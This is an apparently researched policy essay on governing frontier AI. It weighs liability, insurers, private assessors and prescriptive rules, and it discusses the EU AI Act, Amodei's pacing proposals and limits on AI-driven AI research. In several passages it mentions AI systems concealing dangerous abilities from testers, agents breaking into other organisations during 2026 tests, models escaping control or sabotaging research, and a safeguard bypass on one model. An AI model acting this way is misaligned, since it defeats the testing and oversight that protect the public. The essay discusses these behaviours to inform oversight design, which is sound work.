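The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive. The model's formulas give these profits for the regulator:

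| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it covers the companies that better testing can influence. When a regulator paid by bounty invests in good tests, these companies behave safely to avoid being caught. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses money, so it stops investing and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would still have nobody to catch, and it might also tempt regulators to exaggerate problems.

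Assessors paid only for passing results would earn the most by approving everyone. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but assessors could still save money by running poor tests. The vigilant incentive rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it. It can still fail when companies are always safe, because regulators can then save money by letting their tests get worse, as some do in the model.

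The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering what regulators miss, which the model assumes it always does. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a regulator with poor tests would have a 90% chance of keeping its payment, so good tests would be worthwhile only if the payment were more than ten times their cost.

Bova and colleagues do not model bribery or other ways companies might win over their regulators. They acknowledge that winning the AI race could be so valuable that a company could offer a regulator more than the government does. They expect this to be harder in a large market, where a company would have to influence many regulators. Their model has 50 regulators, but frontier AI might have only two or three.

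### Which safeguards could work for AI?

**Random assignment** would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient IVO. It would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make oversight cheaper, although the government could give more work to the IVOs with the best records. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but with only two IVOs, a developer would have a good chance of getting the same one again, so the IVO might still want to please the developer. Switching IVOs would also be expensive if a new one needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

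**Pooled fees** would be easier to arrange. The government could charge every large developer and pay the IVOs itself, so an IVO would lose no income by criticising a developer. The fees would have to be high enough to pay for good tests. But a developer might still offer an IVO money secretly, or consulting work openly, so someone would have to check the IVOs' reports.

**Repeat checks** could change an IVO's incentives. In the example at the start, suppose an independent team repeated one in five assessments, and the government closed any IVO found to have wrongly excused a client from the safeguard. An IVO that did this to keep a client worth $5 million a year would face a 20% chance of losing its $100 million business, an expected loss of $20 million. The government would not need to employ all the checkers itself, as Gujarat's regulator showed by relying on engineering colleges. This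 partly answers Weil's objection about expertise, though officials would still have to decide who was right when the IVO and the checkers disagreed.

A second team could repeat a test on exactly the same AI model, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. Repeating the test would reveal whether an IVO had skipped it or misreported the result, but not whether the model had a danger that the test could not detect.

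The government could test whether IVOs can detect hidden dangers by planting some. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A developer could, for example, train a copy of its model to conceal a dangerous ability, without telling the IVO. Suppose a good IVO finds 80% of such flaws and a poor one finds 30%. If the government planted ten and required an IVO to find at least seven, the good one would pass 88% of the time and the poor one about 1%. The results would be less useful if real dangers were harder to find than planted ones.

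**Licence revocation** would work much better if the government based it on these checks than on catastrophes, which are so rare that a good IVO and a bad one would probably both have clean records for years. The government could also use smaller penalties, such as fines or withheld fees, so that officials had options between closing an IVO and doing nothing.

**Assessor liability** would add little incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes. An IVO worth $100 million cannot lose more than that, and it would probably lose its business after a catastrophe even without liability. Weil prefers insurers as verifiers partly because they would have more of their own money at stake. Penalties for false reports would be more useful, since the government could impose them before anyone was hurt.

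**Published methods** would let outside researchers criticise weak tests and compare IVOs. Under SB 813, IVOs must report every year on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence, according to Mondaq. But if IVOs published every test question, developers could train their models to pass, and some questions about biological weapons might help terrorists. They could instead publish their general methods and how often they missed planted flaws, and show the exact tests only to the people checking their work.

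### Are there enough qualified assessors?

*Regulatory Markets* names a few organizations that already do this kind of work: METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Deloitte bought in 2024. But METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and Ball expects private regulators to recruit at least some of their experts from developers. Former employees may understand the risks unusually well, but they may also have friends at their old company or share its assumptions about which risks matter.

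California's AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The second rule covers people who have recently left a developer, but assessors who hope to work for one later also have a reason to be lenient. Making assessors wait before joining a company they had reviewed would reduce that temptation, though it might also discourage people from becoming assessors.

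Money is probably not the main obstacle. If five developers each needed 30 assessors, and checking a fifth of their work took another 30, the 180 people would cost $180 million a year at $1 million each. The largest developers covered by the FRONTIER Act would each have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the assessors would cost at most about 1% of the five companies' average annual spending.

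It would be harder to find 180 people who could recognise a dangerous model that was hiding its abilities, especially if the government also limited how many could come from developers. Training more people would take time, and experience with today's models might not prepare them for the next ones. If the government licensed weak assessors to fill the gap, official approval might be poor evidence that a model was safe.

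## When should prescriptive rules replace incentives?

In August 2024 Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in two or three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his position slightly sooner, in June 2026, when he called for mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he thought Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity around the world, showed that transparency laws were no longer enough.

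A prescriptive rule makes sense when incentives are too weak to make developers adopt a safeguard and officials know of one worth requiring. The passage of time is not a good reason to change the law. Five tests could show whether a particular risk meets both conditions.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by d. A developer that can lose at most A, and is certain to be held liable, buys the safeguard only if A is at least c ÷ d. Society gains whenever the harm, L, is greater than c ÷ d. Liability therefore fails when:

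A < c ÷ d < L

In the $1 trillion catastrophe example, the $300 million safeguard lowers the probability by 0.05 percentage points, so c ÷ d is $600 billion. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments is far less than that. But its owners could also lose the value of their shares, and the company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). By that measure, the company has enough to lose that it would buy the safeguard if it thought victims had at least a 40% chance of winning in court.

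This is a good reason not to assume that every developer is judgment-proof, but it does not apply to smaller developers or larger disasters. If the catastrophe did $16 trillion of harm, as Covid-19 may have done in the United States, the same reduction in risk would be worth $8 billion a year to society but at most $750 million a year to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

Some harm is also irreversible. A government can learn from a limited accident and tighten the law, but it can't do so after human extinction. Taken alone, this argument could justify almost any rule against even a tiny chance of extinction, so legislators should at least ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Near-miss damages or fees for risk could make developers pay in advance, but both were still proposals in late 2026, so liability was too weak for the very worst catastrophes.

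### Harm that nobody can trace

A developer has little to fear from a lawsuit if nobody can connect its model to the harm. Officials could check for this problem by asking whether investigators could identify the model, and what its developer did wrong, from existing records.

In 2026, OpenAI identified its own AI as the intruder at Hugging Face within days, but Google took about four months to disclose its model's break-ins. In both cases, the public relied on the developer to disclose what had happened. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI's role in many cyberattacks to stay hidden from victims and insurers.

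A government could respond with a narrow rule that requires developers to keep logs of what their models do and report serious incidents, while relying on liability to guide their choice of safeguards. That would work for models on a company's own servers but would do nothing about a model that a terrorist had downloaded or stolen. The case for rules about security and release is therefore stronger for those risks.

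### A measure that experts agree on

The main argument for incentives is that developers know more than officials about how to make AI safe. Developers lose that advantage if everyone knows which measure works. If inspectors can also check that developers have adopted it, a rule can achieve what full liability would, without waiting for an accident.

Road safety shows that prescriptive rules can work well. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) describes how Britain dropped its speed limits in 1931, after many drivers had ignored them. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934. In 1935 the government introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, which police enforced with unmarked cars and more than 75,000 fines in a year. Deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year, though the speed limit may not explain the whole drop, because Britain also made new drivers take a test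 in 1935. When the Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, deaths fell by 13% in a year. These rules seem to have worked better than compulsory car insurance, which may have increased deaths.

In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that nobody can measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. He says officials can't enforce a threshold for blocking models until someone develops those measurements, which Amodei concedes are unfinished. There is more agreement about ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can reach sensitive files.

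Even a good safety measure may become outdated. A law that requires one could let developers use an alternative if they show inspectors that the alternative works at least as well, and the law could expire unless legislators renew it.

### Private checks that fail

Insurers and private regulators could make detailed rules unnecessary by pressing developers to improve their safety plans. If insurers withdrew, or private regulators approved nearly every developer, that reason for avoiding detailed rules would no longer hold. Officials could check whether any insurer with a large sum at stake inspects each developer, and how often private regulators miss dangers that a second team finds.

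By late 2026 insurers were offering developers only a few hundred million dollars of cover. A supporter of incentives could fairly reply that insurance had not been properly tested, because no law had required more cover. Insurers might also be right to avoid a risk they can't assess, and their refusal is not evidence that a government could assess it better. Private regulators had no record to judge, because California had not yet designated any IVOs and Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act.

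Without a deadline, developers could escape both incentives and prescriptive rules while everyone waited for evidence on whether the incentives worked. A legislature could set the deadline in advance. For example, a prescriptive rule could take effect in two years unless every frontier developer had $2 billion of cover from an insurer that inspected it.

### One careless developer

According to Mathur, Amodei wants legislation mainly because a single company's failure could endanger the public even if most developers followed safety standards. Suppose four developers each have a 0.02% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth has a 0.5% chance. The fifth accounts for 86% of the total risk. If the four careful developers halved their own risk, the total would fall by 0.04 percentage points. A minimum standard that brought the fifth down to 0.1% would cut the total ten times as much,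 by 0.4 points.

Liability might bankrupt a careless developer, but only after a catastrophe. Lawsuits over smaller accidents may take years, during which the developer could train several new models. An agency could act sooner if it had inspectors and the power to stop a training run.

A national rule may not reach a careless developer in another country, and could even help that developer by slowing its more careful rivals. Amodei thinks the United States has some room to slow down because he estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, and he wants export controls to preserve that lead. On his estimate, a rule could delay American developers by two months without erasing their lead, but not by two years.

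This condition at least partly held in 2026. Four developers had let agents break into other organisations, so more than one company had been careless, and they had finished the tests before any court or regulator could intervene. But the harm was small, and the claim that a similar lapse could soon be catastrophic is still a forecast.

### Using rules and liability together

A rule can be adopted alongside liability. In Shavell's model, combining the two works best when companies can't pay for all the harm or may escape a lawsuit. The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They showed that negligence law can produce the wrong amount of care if companies don't know what a court will consider reasonable.

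Consider the $10 billion incident again, with the $300 million measure that cuts its yearly probability from 10% to 5%. Suppose that after an incident, a jury would find the developer negligent 35% of the time if it had skipped the measure, and 20% of the time if it had adopted it:

| Developer's choice | Yearly cost of measure | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the measure | $0 | $350 million | $350 million |
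| Adopt the measure | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |

The developer would skip a measure that prevents $500 million of expected harm, even though it could pay any damages. A rule requiring the measure would solve this. Unpredictable courts can also make companies take too much care, if a little more spending greatly improves their chances with a jury. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson therefore recommend setting the legal minimum below the ideal level of care when liability also applies, because some companies will exceed it.

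Lawsuits can also reveal dangers that officials missed. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes Catherine Sharkey's comparison of AI to medicines, whose full risks are still uncertain when the government approves them. Manufacturers then either tell the regulator what they learn or face lawsuits over harm that appears later. A Lawfare article on product liability for AI likewise recommends combining close monitoring before release with lawsuits afterwards. Another Lawfare article gives tort law an important but secondary role, and says an agency would be preferable if a country could have only one of the two.

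Regulation can displace liability if the law is badly written. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits claiming the device was unsafe. If Congress created a similar approval system for AI and said nothing about lawsuits, developers would probably argue that approval protected them too. They might then have less reason to look for dangers that the government's tests missed.

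### From principles to rules

A rule also does not have to be detailed from the start. In their work on principles and rules, Schuett and colleagues treat how specific a requirement should be and who should write it as separate questions. They consider nine safety practices individually, including model evaluations and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because one may be ready for a detailed rule long before another.

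Their preference for starting with broad principles depends on several assumptions, and they accept that more detailed rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. The assumptions can therefore serve as criteria. Requirements should become more specific as:

- researchers understand a risk better and it changes less quickly
- safety practices mature, so developers have less to gain from inventing their own
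- regulators gain expertise and access to information
- developers find vague requirements harder to cope with

More specific rules are easier to enforce but more likely to become outdated. A principle might require only that developers protect their weights from theft. A more specific requirement could be that the protection must withstand a month-long attack by professional hackers. A detailed rule might specify which computers developers may store weights on and how many employees must approve a transfer.

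Most of these criteria still favoured principles in late 2026. AI was changing faster than before, and even Anthropic could not say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But the last criterion has shifted the other way for the richest companies, since a developer that has raised $81 billion can tolerate some legal uncertainty.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already regulates AI developers directly. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the models against cyberattacks.

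The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The $300 million safeguard would cost less than risking that fine if the chance of punishment were above 20%.

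The EU AI Act is closer to the approach Schuett and colleagues recommend than to a list of required safeguards. It sets broad duties, and a voluntary code of practice, published by the Commission in 2025, explains how developers can meet them. Developers may use other methods if they can show that these are adequate. This flexibility avoids making today's practices permanent requirements, but officials must still decide whether a developer has done enough. The Act also applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it gives officials less control over a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. At the end of November 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so it was too soon to tell whether they prevent harm.

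### Amodei's proposals for government review

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for US legislation. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His proposals would still give the government far more power than SB 53 does:

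| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed private bodies would test models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's |
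| Speed limits | A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security |

Under Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal, the government would have to follow a set procedure before blocking a model, and the responsible agency could extend the waiting period (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026, in Japanese). He suggests bank supervision as a template for embedded evaluators. He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas.

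Amodei supports a narrower form of liability than Weil does. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that obeying it "should not protect AI companies from liability", which rules out a shield like the one in Ball's proposal. But he supports liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". In the pathogen scenario, a jury might assign 90% of the fault to the killer and 10% to the developer. If the law made each party pay only its own share, the developer would owe $2 billion of $20 billion in damages. Amodei wants regulation alongside negligence liability rather than strict liability, and he explicitly rejects the view that liability is enough.

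Mowshowitz agrees about combining the two but doubts that the assessments and audits would have much force. He points out that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real safety plan, and expects companies could do the same with risk reports. He also says developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

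Other critics doubt that Anthropic will support the laws it describes. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says he agrees with many of the proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. The company's reaction to a stronger bill will be better evidence than the essay. Such a bill may come soon because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though the White House may resist.

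### The costs of government review

A government with the power to block dangerous models might also use it on safe ones. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, saying that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the method was to ask Fable to fix some code, which revealed weaknesses that other available models could easily find. He thinks Anthropic could not have prevented this without removing much of the model's ability to program. The administration complained that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had not taken the problem seriously, so the facts are disputed. The models were still unavailable a week later.

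Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to society, so blocking it for 60 days costs about $820 million. If officials wrongly block nine safe models for every dangerous one, the ten blocks cost about $8.2 billion. They are still worthwhile if stopping the dangerous model lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.82 percentage points. Government review can therefore be worthwhile despite many mistakes if it catches very dangerous models, but not if it mostly catches trivial weaknesses.

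Rules can also favour large companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.1% from one earning $50 billion. The thresholds would spare small start-ups this cost, but not a company that is just becoming a serious competitor.

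Regulators might also come to serve the industry. Hot Air claims that the evaluators Amodei wants to empower would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is hostile to Anthropic and exaggerates when it says the company controls all of these organisations, but it is reasonable for evaluators to disclose their funding and former jobs. Random assignment and repeat checks, which made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, could also help.

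### Opponents of government review

*The Real AI Fear*, a *Wall Street Journal* column (Kessler, 2026), argues that liability makes companies safer than regulation does. BMW and Mercedes won German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but paused the technology in 2026. The companies cited costs, but Kessler thinks they feared that courts would blame the carmaker rather than the driver for crashes. If he is right, liability led them to pause a product that regulators had allowed. But liability handles car crashes well because they are frequent, easy to trace and small enough for BMW to pay for.

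The investor Joe Lonsdale has used liability as an argument against AI regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but says this is not a reason to reject regulation. The case for using both liability and regulation supports his view, at least for harms that a company couldn't pay for.

Others object to anything that slows AI down, which would include expensive liability as well as rules. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, quoted by Crooked Timber, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Delaying a new medicine could lead to deaths, but a catastrophe would kill people too, so his claim does not settle whether to slow AI down.

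Some opponents think neither incentives nor government review would be strong enough. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so reviewing models one at a time would give companies official approval while they kept taking risks. This is a serious objection to licensing models on weak evidence. But a ban on superintelligence would also need a way to tell which systems were too capable, unless it used a cruder limit such as computing power.

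### Three possible rules

The case for a rule depends on the measure, as three of the most discussed ones show:

| Test | Protecting model weights | Testing before internal use | Limiting AI-driven AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be unpayable or irreversible? | Yes, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | Yes, if a model escapes control | Yes, if developers lose control of the process |
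| Would it be hard to trace? | Often | Less often, if the developer keeps logs | Perhaps, if people no longer understand the research |
| Do experts agree on a measure that inspectors can check? | Largely, for basic security | On whether a test took place, but not on which tests are enough | No |
| Have private checks failed? | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Could one lapse endanger everyone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

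**Protecting model weights** is the strongest case for a rule now. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and victims might never learn where the model came from. Inspectors can test the protection by hiring people to attack it, and Amodei's proposal includes such tests. Companies already have some reason to protect their weights, because a thief would get a valuable product. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had delayed training a model for more than a month to improve this protection. But a theft could cause the public much greater losses than the developer, which can lose only its own business. Lawmakers could start by requiring basic controls and the ability to withstand a realistic attack, but they should not assume that any known method would stop a determined government.

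**Testing before internal use** needs a more flexible rule. A model could escape or sabotage research inside the company before its public release, so testing only at release would miss these dangers. An inspector can easily check that a developer assessed the risks and ran the tests it promised, but choosing the tests is much harder. The law could therefore require an assessment that an outside reviewer finds adequate, without specifying every test. It would also have to allow some internal use for the testing itself. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so the first detailed requirement should probably be strong containment, including checks that a test environment has no unintended internet access.

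**Limiting AI-driven AI research** is the measure that developers have the least incentive to adopt and about which the least is known. A developer that stops using its best model for research gives up its lead unless rivals do the same. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, much shorter than the one it wants Congress to require. The wait exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check those decisions better than the public can.

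Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous frontier model, which was only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one uncertain model of AI progress, but they suggest that the length of the wait matters less than what developers are allowed to do during it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks developers need to stop rather than slow down.

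On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would address the danger more directly than a waiting period, but they would be harder to enforce because inspectors cannot yet measure superhuman intelligence. Congress could begin with a temporary waiting period and require developers to give evaluators their research records. Evaluators could then check whether the wait gave people enough time to find problems in a new model before it helped to build the next one.
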